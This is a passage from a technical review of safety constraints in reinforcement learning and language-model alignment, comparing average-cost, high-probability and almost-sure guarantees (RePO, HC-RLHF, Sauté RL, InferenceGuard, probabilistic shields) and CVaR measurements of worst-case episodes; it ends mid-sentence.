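An average over prompts can hide a harmful response to one prompt if the responses to others are safe enough to offset it. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, a model's responses to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model is "expected safe" even though the second response is harmful. They call a model "critically safe" only if every response to every prompt has a cost of at most zero.

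One training experiment used prompts on which the language model Alpaca-7B already had an average cost below zero, even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF's constraint did not make the model safer. This is expected because the method's Lagrange multiplier falls once the average cost is within the limit. Near the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch of 128 were still unsafe.

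Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces negative costs with zero before averaging. The penalty is

λ × E[max(C(x, y), 0)]

where λ is a weight. In the two-prompt example, the average is now (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5, so the harmless response no longer cancels the harmful one. With a budget of zero, this is the average excess E[(C − d)₊], which is zero only if harmful responses have probability zero.

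Peng and colleagues prove that the strict problem is equivalent to one with this penalty, provided λ can grow without limit. If the average excess is above zero, a large enough λ makes the penalty outweigh any reward. If the average excess is zero, the penalty disappears, leaving only the reward.

The program applies this idea to one batch of responses at a time:

1. It generates a response to each prompt and computes its reward and cost.
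2. For responses with a cost of at most zero, it trains the model only to be more helpful.
3. For the others, it trains the model on a weighted combination of higher reward and lower cost, with λ setting the weight on cost.
4. It increases λ in proportion to the batch's average excess, up to a fixed maximum.

The table gives results for two language models. The cost model evaluated responses to test prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts. GPT-4o, another language model, evaluated responses to different prompts, mostly from other datasets, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

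| Language model | Further training | Mean cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

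After Safe RLHF, Llama3.2-3B had a mean cost far below zero, but 23% of its responses were still unsafe according to the same cost model. The low costs of the safe responses offset the costs of the unsafe ones in the mean. RePO reduced the unsafe share to under 9% and also scored higher on helpfulness than Safe RLHF.

RePO does not guarantee that every response is safe. The theorem assumes exact averages and no upper limit on λ, while the program estimates averages from batches and caps λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B. RePO also relies on a learned cost model, and it treats a harmful response as safe if the model gives that response a negative cost. Dai and colleagues' cost models classified about 96% of responses correctly in the first round and about 85% in the next two. In their abstract, Peng and colleagues claim greater safety across "nearly all prompts", which is weaker than critical safety and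 fits the results better.

### Between the average and every prompt

Other methods limit more than the average without requiring every response to be safe. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, study supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers instead of rewards. For each of 5,000 safety prompts, they measure how much less likely the model becomes to give the desired safe answer. They allow this likelihood to fall by more than a set amount on at most 5% of the prompts.

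The constraint limits how many prompts get worse responses, but not which prompts or how much worse the responses are. Up to 250 of the 5,000 prompts could get much worse responses, including every prompt about self-harm if there are no more than 250 of them. The constraint also covers only the prompts in the safety dataset. Entesari and Fazlyab note that estimating it from small batches can lead to violations.

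Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the whole distribution of a model's costs with that of a reference model, whereas the earlier High-confidence RLHF limits the expected cost. Ideally, the new model would exceed any given cost no more often than the reference model does. But the constraint in their algorithm adds up the improvements across the distribution without subtracting any deterioration. A model could therefore satisfy it by making its typical responses much less harmful, even if its worst 1% became more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not by itself show that a model meets the ideal. The measure also pools all prompts, so harm can shift from one kind of prompt to another.

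### When deployment differs from training

An expected-cost guarantee applies to one distribution of starting states. In the example with costs of 10 and 300, the policy exceeds its budget once bad starts make up 5.2% instead of 5%. If they make up 10%, perhaps because a hospital treats more patients with heart disease, J_C for the same policy rises to 39.

If costs are never negative, the guarantee still limits the expected cost when the same starts occur with different probabilities. If no start becomes more than twice as likely, the expected cost can at most double, so a policy with a J_C of 24.5 stays at or below 49. But the guarantee doesn't limit the cost from a start that never occurred in training.

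FAC's constraint is more robust to such changes. If V(s) is at most 25 for every feasible start s, the average over any mix of those starts is also at most 25. But the algorithm weights each start by its probability in training, so it learns little about very rare starts and nothing about starts that never occur.

When costs can be negative, adding ordinary prompts to the mix can hide harm. Suppose a model's responses have a cost of 5 on every dangerous prompt and −10 on every ordinary one. The model meets an average-cost limit of zero as long as dangerous prompts make up at most two-thirds of the total, even though it answers every one of them harmfully. Users may send a very different mix, and someone who wants harmful answers may send only dangerous prompts. Dai and colleagues partly address this with red-teaming, in which researchers look for prompts that produce harmful responses and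 add them to the next round of training.

Peng and colleagues' results show how much safety can vary between sets of prompts. With GPT-4o as the judge, Alpaca-7B trained with RePO gave safe responses to 94% of prompts from the dataset used in training, but only 49% from a set called PhysicalSafety. For Safe RLHF, the figures were 81% and 22%. One PhysicalSafety prompt asks for a reason to remove plaque by holding soda in the mouth for an hour. These prompts may be harder, since the original model's rate also fell, from 48% to 16%. Even so, penalizing every harmful response during training did not make the model reliably safe on unfamiliar prompts.

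The cost model can also become less reliable on unfamiliar prompts. Peng and colleagues did not use theirs to judge PhysicalSafety and similar sets because it might be inaccurate on them. A designer who used the same cost model to monitor a deployed model could therefore see a low average cost while harmful responses became more common.

### Why designers still use the average

A strict constraint may be impossible to satisfy. The car that is 30 metres from an obstacle has no safe policy, so a constraint that covered every starting state would rule out every policy. Language models have a similar problem because they normally give every possible sequence of tokens a nonzero probability. If any possible response to a prompt is harmful, such a model can't meet the strict constraint exactly unless the designer blocks unlikely tokens or filters the output.

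A strict constraint is also hard to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 512 tokens, there are more than 10^2300 possible responses to each prompt. An average is much easier to estimate. Liu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 16.70 in cost. With that standard deviation, 10,000 independent responses give the mean cost with a standard error of only about 0.17. A designer could be confident that the mean is below zero without knowing the worst response the model might give.

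A strict constraint also makes training difficult. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) uses the averaged constraint because the strict version requires the cost of every possible response to stay below the limit, which is hard to achieve with neural networks. Peng and colleagues add that a strict constraint may leave no strictly safe policy, and the usual theory for primal-dual methods requires one.

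These are good reasons to train with an averaged constraint, especially when occasional failures are tolerable or another safeguard can catch them.

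## Is "with high probability" the same as "almost surely"?

Many papers give safety guarantees that hold "with high probability" or "almost surely". The first kind allows some probability of failure, while the second rules out every failure that has a positive probability. Both also depend on what the probability is taken over. In many theorems it is taken over the data used for learning, and the guarantee about the agent's episodes still holds only on average.

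### Three statements about probability

Let G be the event that a theorem promises, such as "the episode stays within budget".

| Phrase | Statement |
|---|---|
| "With high probability" | P(G) ≥ 1 − δ for one stated δ |
| "With arbitrarily high probability" | The designer picks any δ above zero in advance, and the algorithm then achieves P(G) ≥ 1 − δ |
| "Almost surely" or "with probability one" | P(G) = 1 |

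No convention fixes how small δ must be for 1 − δ to count as a high probability. If G concerns single episodes and δ is 0.001, the first statement allows about 1,000 failures in a million episodes.

The second statement is easy to confuse with the third, because δ can be as close to zero as the designer likes. But δ cannot be zero, and each smaller value costs more data or more reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* gives an explicit price. Its method has to find out which transitions between states are possible and which of them can cause damage, so it samples each action N times in each state. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, the samples include all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

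N ≥ (1/μ) × ln(2S²A/δ)

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With 10 states, 4 actions and μ = 0.1, this takes 97 samples per action for a δ of 0.05, and 206 for a δ of one in a million. The price rises slowly, but it is infinite at δ = 0, because a rare transition can always fail to turn up by chance.

The designer also has to assume a value for μ. If one dangerous transition really has a probability of 0.001, 97 samples miss it about 91% of the time.

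### What the probability covers

Once the list of transitions is complete, the method can find policies that keep the damage within budget with probability one. The full guarantee therefore combines a probability over the samples used for learning with a probability-one claim about the episodes that follow.

| Result | Outer layer | Inner layer |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, by Liu and colleagues | Probability at least 1 − δ | Every policy used in training has an expected cost within budget |
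| Lu and Yi's algorithm | Probability at least 1 − ζ | An episode exceeds the budget with probability at most δ |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* | Probability at least 1 − δ | An episode stays within budget with probability one |

A smaller δ makes OptPess-LP's bound more likely to hold, but even with a δ of one in a billion, the bound limits only the average cost.

Failures are also spread differently across robots in the two layers. If a δ of 0.05 applies to episodes, each robot may fail on 5% of its trips, but if it applies to training runs, up to 5% of robots may have no guarantee for as long as they are in use.

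### High-confidence RLHF

Safe RLHF trains a language model under a limit on average cost, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test before the model's release. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. It splits the prompts into a training set and a test set.
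2. It trains a model on the training set under a deliberately pessimistic constraint. The average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must be at most a limit τ.
3. It generates responses to the test prompts and computes an upper bound on the model's expected cost: the average cost + t × s/√m. Here m is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t grows as δ shrinks.
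4. It returns the model if this bound is at most τ. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The theorem guarantees that the probability of returning a model with an expected cost above τ is at most δ. Like OptPess-LP's theorem, it limits the probability that an expected cost is too high.

Suppose the test uses 4,000 responses, their costs have a standard deviation of 10, and τ is zero. The bound adds about 0.20 to the average cost when δ is 0.1 and about 0.75 when δ is one in a million. A model with an average cost of −1 passes in both cases. If its costs followed a bell curve, about 46% of its responses would still have a cost above zero.

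The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a model which passes the test is safe with probability 1 − δ, because it counts "No Solution Found" as a safe outcome. Suppose training always produces a model whose expected cost is just above the limit. If δ is 0.1, nearly 10% of these models pass the test by luck, and all of them are unsafe. A designer who repeated the procedure until a model passed would end up with an unsafe one.

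HC-RLHF did much better than this in the experiments. Chittepu and colleagues ran it 30 times on a small language model, Qwen2-1.5B, with a δ of 0.1. Every model passed the test, and none had an expected cost above the limit on a large held-out dataset. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 trials would show no failures about 4% of the time. The researchers also trained Llama3.2-3B with five limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but the researchers caution that one trial per limit is too few to establish a failure rate.

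According to the cost model, 97% to 99% of responses from the HC-RLHF models were safe. A model can therefore pass the test and still give one to three harmful responses in every hundred.

The guarantee assumes that the average cost in the test is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test set. It also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in training, but Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

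The learned cost is another weak point. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from labels that mark responses as safe or unsafe, but HC-RLHF's learns only from comparisons of which response is more harmful. Adding 10 to every cost wouldn't change how well the model fits those comparisons, so this training doesn't make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful.

### How an almost-sure constraint works

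*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses plane landings to explain why high probability may not be enough. If each landing succeeds with probability 0.99, an airport with 500 landings a day would average five failures a day. The paper therefore requires the total cost of an episode to stay within its limit almost surely.

To meet this limit and still earn much reward, an agent often has to track the damage it has already done. In the left-or-right example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, the policy that goes left exactly five times needs a counter. An agent that ignores its past damage goes left with the same probability at every step. If that probability is above zero, some episodes contain six moves to the left, which breaks a limit of 5. The only safe policy of this kind always goes right and earns no reward.

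In a variant of the example, going left causes damage only 60% of the time. An agent with a counter can keep going left until it has suffered five units of damage, earning a reward of about 8.3 on average and never less than 5. The best policy that limits expected damage to 5 earns the same average reward, but it earns nothing in about 11% of episodes.

Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented") builds the counter into the state in three steps:

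1. It adds a number z to the state. At the start of an episode, z equals the budget d.
2. After each step, it subtracts the cost of that step from z. (With discounting, it also divides the result by γ.)
3. It leaves the original objective unchanged while z is zero or more, and imposes an infinite penalty once z is negative.

This removes the constraint from the problem, so a designer can use a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Costs must never be negative, so that an overspent budget stays overspent. Because z starts at d, the designer can also vary d during training and obtain one policy that works for many budgets.

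The guarantee holds with probability one because the penalty for exceeding the budget is infinite. If a policy exceeds the budget in even one episode out of a billion, its average penalty is infinite, so a policy with a finite average penalty has zero probability of exceeding it. The agent still optimises an average, but no amount of reward in other episodes can make up for a violation.

Computers cannot learn from infinite penalties, so Sootla and colleagues replace infinity with a large number n, which lets the agent trade safety for reward again. Suppose a risky policy earns 1 more reward on average than the best safe policy but overspends in one episode out of 10,000. If the total penalty for overspending is 1,000, the average penalty is only 0.1, and the risky policy still scores higher. The safe policy scores higher only if the penalty exceeds 10,000. If the model has finitely many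 states, actions and steps, some finite penalty is always large enough, but to choose it the designer has to know how rare the rarest failure is.

Sootla and colleagues prove that as the penalty n grows, the best achievable result converges to the best result under an infinite penalty. They say their method solves the infinite-penalty problem "only approximately". A trained neural network may also fall short of the best policy for the finite penalty.

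### An almost-sure theorem for language models

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to language models. Its method, InferenceGuard, steers the choice of tokens while the model writes a response, without retraining the model, and tracks how much of a safety budget the response has used.

They explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which is a different statement. A probability approaches one if it rises, for example from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, as some other quantity grows, such as the amount of data. Failure remains possible at every point. Their theorem has no such growing quantity, and its proof concludes that the constraint holds with probability 1, so the informal explanation is weaker than the theorem.

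The theorem covers a policy that is optimal for the problem with an infinite penalty. If this policy has a finite expected cost, its responses stay within the safety budget with probability one. The proof is the argument about infinite penalties given above. The theorem has several conditions:

- The penalty for overspending is infinite.
- The policy is exactly optimal.
- The policy's expected cost is finite, which requires that the prompt has at least one possible response within budget.
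- Safety costs are never negative. Safe RLHF's cost model, which InferenceGuard uses in its experiments, can give harmless text a negative cost, so a designer would have to remove the negative values first.

The program that Ji and colleagues tested does not meet the first two conditions, because it uses a finite penalty and searches a limited number of possible responses. In the experiments, it sampled 128 or 512 continuations at a time, each 32 tokens long, and kept the best quarter. When the cost model can only score complete responses, a small neural network predicts whether an unfinished one will stay within budget, and this prediction can be wrong. If no continuation looks safe, the program tries again with different tokens. If the last attempt also finds none, it proceeds with the continuations it has.

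Ji and colleagues set the budget at 10 and measured the share of test responses whose total cost stayed within it. The share was 91.04% for Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and 100% for the safety-trained Beaver-7B-v3.

The theorem is compatible with the measurements because it describes an ideal policy, while the 9% of Alpaca-7B's responses that went over budget came from a program that only approximates that policy. Beaver-7B-v3's perfect score doesn't show that its probability of failure is zero, since a finite test can miss rare failures. The cost model that guided the search also judged the results, so a harmful response that it gave a low cost would count as safe.

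The measurements are still good evidence for tracking the budget within each response. Ji and colleagues compared InferenceGuard with methods that add a fixed multiple of the safety cost to the task cost. Some of these methods had a reasonable average cost, but all produced responses that exceeded the budget. InferenceGuard had the highest safety rate on both models.

The program would come closer to the theorem if it computed the cost of each finished response and replaced any that is over budget with a standard refusal. As long as the refusal is itself within budget, every response would then meet the limit according to the cost model. This check would not catch harm that the cost model misses, and Ji and colleagues leave attempts to trick the model into harmful answers to future work.

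### Shields

A shield checks each action an agent chooses and replaces the unsafe ones. A classical shield uses a model of the environment to block every action after which the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding an accident. If an episode starts in a state from which the agent can avoid accidents, the shield prevents them throughout the episode. This holds for any policy, even an untrained one, so a classical shield gives a worst-case guarantee within the assumed model.

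Such a shield can leave the agent with very little freedom. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of one in a simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. The shield allowed only 2% of the actions chosen by an agent trained to maximise reward without regard to safety.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, propose a more permissive rule. The risk of an action is the probability of an eventual accident if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. Their shield allows an action if

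ρ × (risk of the action) ≤ risk of the safest action

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. They call this number δ, and the method is known as a δ-shield, but it is not a permitted failure probability. When ρ is 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and when ρ is 0 it allows everything. If the safest action has a risk of 40%, a ρ of 0.5 allows actions with a risk of 80%. If the safest action has no risk, any ρ above zero blocks every risky action.

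According to the abstract, the shield enables decisions to meet safety constraints "with high probability". But the rule compares actions one at a time and sets no limit on the risk of a whole episode. Heck and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that can be pictured as a robot making a journey in three stages. In each of the first two, it can take a safe road or a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. The third stage has a 10% chance of a crash whatever the robot does. The designer wants the total risk to be at most 20%.

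| Shortcuts taken | Probability of a crash | Within the 20% limit? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Yes |
| One | 1 − 0.9² = 19% | Yes |
| Two | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% | No |

At both junctions, the safe road has a risk of 10% and the shortcut has a risk of 19%, because the definition of risk assumes safe behaviour afterwards. The δ-shield allows both shortcuts if ρ is at most 10/19, or about 0.53, and neither if ρ is higher. If it allows both, the total risk can reach 27.1%. No value of ρ makes the shield allow only one shortcut, although taking just one would meet the limit. With 20 such junctions and a ρ of 0.5, the total risk could reach 89%, even though each shortcut has a risk of 19%.

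The problem also appeared in Heck and colleagues' experiments. In one task, an agent manages a device's power so that it serves as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. Without a shield, the agent failed with probability 47.9%. A variant of the δ-shield that limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio, with its limit set to 1%, blocked nothing and left that probability unchanged.

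### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

An ideal shield would keep every agent's accident probability within the limit and never interfere with an agent that already meets it. Classical shields do both when the limit is zero. Heck and colleagues prove that for every limit strictly between zero and one, there is an environment with only five states in which no shield can do both.

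In their example, a coin toss sends a car down the left or the right road. On either road, the driver can be careful, which is always safe, or reckless, which always causes an accident. The probability of an accident must not exceed 50%. A driver who is reckless on only one road meets this limit exactly, while a driver who is reckless on both has an accident every time.

Now suppose the car is on the left road and the driver is about to be reckless. The shield has two options:

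- It can block the driver. This interferes with drivers who would have been careful on the right road and so already meet the limit.
- It can let the driver continue. To keep the total risk at 50%, it must then block recklessness on the right road, which interferes with drivers who are reckless only there.

Either way, the shield interferes with someone who meets the limit. The same argument works for other limits. For a limit of 10%, for example, 80% of journeys would end safely before the coin toss.

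The limit applies to everything the driver might do, but the shield can observe only the current episode. When the limit is zero, recklessness on either road is unacceptable regardless of what the driver would do on the other, so the shield can check each episode separately.

Heck and colleagues describe several compromises, which treat the example as follows.

| Shield | Reckless on the left | Reckless on the right | Highest possible accident probability |
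|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: assumes safe behaviour on the road not taken | Allowed | Allowed | 100% |
| Pessimistic: assumes the worst behaviour on the road not taken | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |
| Saturated: allows as much as it can without breaking the limit | Allowed | Blocked | 50% |

A saturated shield could just as well allow recklessness only on the right. Heck and colleagues build shields that approach saturation step by step. They start by allowing only the safest actions, then add choices that the agent has made in the past. After each addition, they compute the highest accident probability that any agent could have under the shield, and undo the addition if this exceeds the limit. In the slippery corridor, with a limit of 20%, one of these shields allowed 97% of the reward-seeking agent's actions, while the classical shield allowed 2%. The agent's failure probability was 12.5%.

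The shield can also learn while the agent is in use, but it must not change its rules in the middle of an episode. Otherwise, it could allow a driver to be reckless after being sent left and also after being sent right, which would bring the total risk back to 100%.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the shield part of the problem in which the agent trains. An agent trained this way keeps its probability of an accident below a chosen threshold, and its reward is close to the best possible. However, the method enlarges the set of states and actions, which can slow learning. The paper mentions "exactly zero" constraint violations under certain conditions, but the constraint itself allows accidents with probability up to the threshold.

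All these guarantees depend on the model. Heck and colleagues assume that the designer knows it completely. Jansen and colleagues estimate how other agents behave by counting their past moves, so an unobserved move gets a probability of zero, and the shield does not protect against it.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for this uncertainty with a second probability. It builds a shield from a fixed dataset and guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every action the shield allows is "θ-safe", meaning that its probability of staying safe is at least 1 − θ. The paper describes this as giving worst-case safety guarantees "with high probability". If δ is 0.05 and θ is 0.2, there is up to a 5% chance that the shield allows actions with a risk above 20%. Otherwise, it still allows actions with a risk of up to 20%. If that risk assumes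 the safest behaviour afterwards, as in the journey with two shortcuts, the risk over a whole episode can exceed 20%.

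## What do measured costs show about the worst episodes?

A bound on average cost does not determine how bad the worst episodes are. Researchers can measure this by running a trained policy many times and recording the cost of each episode, but most evaluations report only the mean. Tetteh and Fleming therefore ran policies trained by five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each and examined the highest-cost episodes.

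### The average of the worst tenth

Their measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst share of episodes. For a share of 10% and 100 test episodes, they sort the costs from lowest to highest and average the last ten:

CVaR at 10% = (C₉₁ + C₉₂ + … + C₁₀₀) / 10

The 90/10 policy has a CVaR of 100, although its mean cost is 10. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR at 10% is within the budget, so this policy fails their test when the budget is 25.

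CVaR is an average over the worst episodes, so a policy that meets a CVaR limit can still have very costly episodes. If one episode in 100 costs 250 and the rest cost nothing, the worst 10 average 25, so the CVaR at 10% is 25.

If costs are never negative, CVaR at 10% is at most ten times the mean, by the same argument as Markov's inequality. A mean of 25 therefore allows a CVaR of up to 250, and only a mean of 2.5 or less guarantees that a policy is tail-safe.

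### Two different failures

In the three navigation tasks, a simple robot must reach a goal (*PointGoal1* and *PointGoal2*) or press a button (*PointButton1*) while avoiding hazards. The layout changes in every episode, and the cost budget is 25. Each table entry is an average over one to four training runs. "Lagrangian" marks algorithms that penalize cost with an adjustable weight.

| Task | Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR at 10% | CVaR as a multiple of the budget | Return (total reward) | Runs |
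|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PointGoal1* | SAC-Lagrangian | 48 | 116 | 4.6 | 25.4 | 3 |
| *PointGoal1* | TRPO-Lagrangian | 47 | 110 | 4.4 | 25.7 | 3 |
| *PointGoal1* | FOCOPS | 52 | 134 | 5.4 | 25.4 | 3 |
| *PointGoal1* | PPO-Lagrangian | 55 | 229 | 9.2 | 10.2 | 4 |
| *PointGoal1* | CPO | 19 | 139 | 5.6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| *PointGoal2* | TRPO-Lagrangian | 87 | 350 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 3 |
| *PointGoal2* | SAC-Lagrangian | 51 | 455 | 18.2 | 0.0 | 1 |
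| *PointButton1* | FOCOPS | 86 | 246 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 3 |
| *PointButton1* | TRPO-Lagrangian | 79 | 353 | 14.1 | 5.2 | 2 |

None of the nine entries is tail-safe, but eight also have mean costs over budget. In those eight cases, the algorithm failed to enforce the expected-cost constraint it was designed for, so they provide little evidence about how bad the worst episodes can be when that constraint is satisfied.

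CPO on *PointGoal1* is the only entry that shows the gap between the average and the worst episodes. Its mean cost of 19 is within budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes had a mean cost of 139. That tenth accounts for about 73% of the total cost, and the other episodes average less than 6. The worst episodes were unsafe even though CPO earned very little reward.

Further tests in the same study add two clearer cases. On *PointPush1*, another navigation task, SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a CVaR of 76, so almost all of its cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. Tetteh and Fleming's own controller had a mean of 20 and a CVaR of 204 on that task. (They list the ratio as 10.2, which is above the possible maximum of 10, presumably because they divided by a rounded mean.)

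In *BCPPO*, Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) trained seven methods on five tasks with five seeds each, using an artificial cost with occasional large spikes. Of the 175 final policies, 18 met the budget on mean cost but exceeded it on CVaR at 5%, the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes. Most combinations of method and task produced no such policy. However, they tested each policy for only 20 episodes, so their CVaR is just the highest cost they saw, and they may have missed policies with rarer spikes.

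### What happens under stricter constraints

If a constraint on mean cost leaves the worst episodes too costly, a designer might try a stricter constraint. Tetteh and Fleming tested four families of stricter constraints on *PointGoal1* and *PointButton1*, in 38 training runs with one seed per configuration.

| Family | How it works | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility gating | The agent learns to predict violations, and in some versions it pursues reward only where it expects to avoid them | 13 |
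| Budget as state | As in Sauté RL, the agent keeps track of its remaining budget and receives a penalty instead of reward once it overspends | 4 |
| Tail-driven price | The price on cost depends on the spread or the worst of the ten latest episodes | 12 |
| Quantile critic | The agent predicts a range of possible future costs for each action, and training penalizes the upper end | 9 |

None of the penalties made a navigation policy tail-safe. As they grew, the reward fell towards zero, while CVaR, the average cost of the worst episodes, stayed above about 130 on *PointGoal1* and between 200 and 420 on *PointButton1*. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the hazards may lie where the robot has to go to complete its task, but their experiment does not establish the cause.

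The results were much better in the locomotion tasks, which involve running under a speed limit. On these tasks they tested their own controller, OQ-SAC, which penalizes the highest quarter of the predicted costs and tries actions that might turn out better than expected. The table gives CVaR at 10%, averaged over three seeds, or five for OQ-SAC on *Walker2d*.

| Task | OQ-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
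|---|---|---|---|
| *HalfCheetah* | 0 | 597 | 581 |
| *Hopper* | 1.0 | 97 | 18 |
| *Ant* | 0.9 | 6.1 | 15 |
| *Walker2d* | 10.7 | 6.8 | 54 |

OQ-SAC's emphasis on high-cost outcomes was not essential to this success. A variant that penalized only the predicted mean was also tail-safe on every seed of the two tasks where Tetteh and Fleming tried it, *HalfCheetah* and *Hopper*. They also trained SAC-Lagrangian on *HalfCheetah* with a budget of 10 instead of 25, and its CVaR was 0 on the one seed they tried. A limit of 10 on the mean still does not guarantee a CVaR below 25.

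Tetteh and Fleming link the contrast to how often an episode is both safe and rewarding. In 200 test episodes on *HalfCheetah*, an OQ-SAC policy stayed within budget every time and earned a high reward. On *PointButton1*, only 7% of episodes were within budget, and on *PointGoal2* the safe episodes earned almost nothing. Tetteh and Fleming describe this link as an association rather than a cause. At least one method controlled the worst episodes on every locomotion task, and none did on any navigation task, so any other difference between the two kinds of task could be responsible.

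The study has other limits. Each CVaR estimate rests on ten episodes, most results use three seeds, and the tasks involve a single kind of cost and no camera images. OQ-SAC used a weight on cost chosen separately for each task. In the tests, each policy took its average action instead of sampling one, so the measured costs may differ from those of the stochastic policy that the algorithm trained.

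### Other ways to measure bad episodes

The share of episodes within budget is easier to understand than CVaR. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports it for the last fifth of training. On *PointGoal1*, again with a budget of 25, only 26% of CPO's episodes were within budget, compared with 56% for Sauté RL, which has been proven to stay within budget almost surely under an infinite penalty. The paper's own method, also called SteinGate, compares the costs of recent episodes with a reference distribution and stops pursuing reward when they differ too much. It kept 99% of episodes within budget.

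SteinGate's episodes within budget earned an average reward of 9.8, so it did not achieve safety by giving up on the task. This suggests the four families' failure on *PointGoal1* may not extend to every method. But the two studies measured different things, and Chemingui and colleagues trained for ten times as many steps. SteinGate also treats a cost of 26 and a cost of 1,000 alike, since both are over the limit. If the 1.3% of its episodes that went over budget had cost 500 each, the CVaR at 10% would have been at least 65.

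Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in *PointGoal1*, using one seed, and found that the CVaR can be higher even when more episodes are within budget. With two hazards, 94% of episodes were within budget and the CVaR was 116. With four, only 62% were within budget, but the CVaR was 82.

Neither measure captures how long the agent stays in danger without a break. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of this during training, called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They calculate it as follows:

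1. Choose a part of training, such as the first third.
2. For each episode in that part, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. In each batch of episodes that the agent collects, keep only the highest of these values.
4. Across all the batches, keep the highest 10%.
5. Average them.

In one of their tests, the agent has 50 steps to approach the centre of a circle, and steps inside the circle are unsafe. CPO and WCSAC, an algorithm designed to limit CVaR, both averaged a cost of 0.11 per step over all of training. But in the final third of training, EMCC was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC, which corresponds to unbroken runs of about 10 and 25 unsafe steps. The real difference is probably larger, because CPO's batches contained ten episodes and WCSAC's only one, and the highest of ten values tends to be higher than a single value. WCSAC's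 final policy was still safer, with a mean cost of 0.01 against CPO's 8.28.

An unsafe agent can also have a low EMCC. In another version of the task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to cut straight through the circle. It spent about nine steps inside the circle in every test episode, exceeding the budget of 5, yet it had the lowest EMCC late in training. An agent that alternated between safe and unsafe steps for 1,000 steps would have an EMCC of 0.001 and a total cost of 500. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the total cost.

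### Averages over seeds

Researchers usually train an algorithm several times, with a different seed each time, and report an average over the resulting policies. Suppose five runs produce policies with mean costs of 5, 8, 10, 12 and 80. The average is 23, which is within a budget of 25, but one policy has a mean cost of more than three times the budget. A designer who trains the algorithm only once may get a policy like that one.

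In a CMDP, low-cost runs cannot offset a high-cost one this way, because J_C is defined for a single policy. The policy with a cost of 80 violates the constraint whatever the costs of the other runs. Readers can notice the problem from the standard deviation, which is about 29 here. When costs cannot be negative, a standard deviation larger than the mean is a sign that a few runs account for most of the cost.

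In the locomotion results, PPO-Lagrangian's average CVaR is 18 on *Hopper* and 15 on *Ant*, both within the budget of 25, but at least one seed on each task exceeded it. OQ-SAC averages 10.7 on *Walker2d*, but one of its five policies reached 28.3. Tetteh and Fleming call a method safe on a task only if every seed is tail-safe, so none of these three results counts as safe. CPO's mean cost of 19 on *PointGoal1* is also an average across policies, in this case from three runs, and some of those policies may have had a mean cost over budget.

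Results for the same algorithm also vary between studies. Tetteh and Fleming's CPO policies had a mean cost of 19 on *PointGoal1* and earned little reward. Eckel and colleagues measured a mean cost of 42.6 with no useful reward. In Chemingui and colleagues' experiments, CPO earned a high reward but went over budget in about three-quarters of episodes. The studies used different settings and amounts of training, so the cost measured for particular trained policies may not hold for the next policy the algorithm produces.

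### What zero observed violations prove

Sometimes a policy passes a test without a single violation. This is good evidence, but it does not show that the probability of a violation is zero. Suppose a fixed policy fails in each episode with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in n episodes is then

(1 − p)ⁿ

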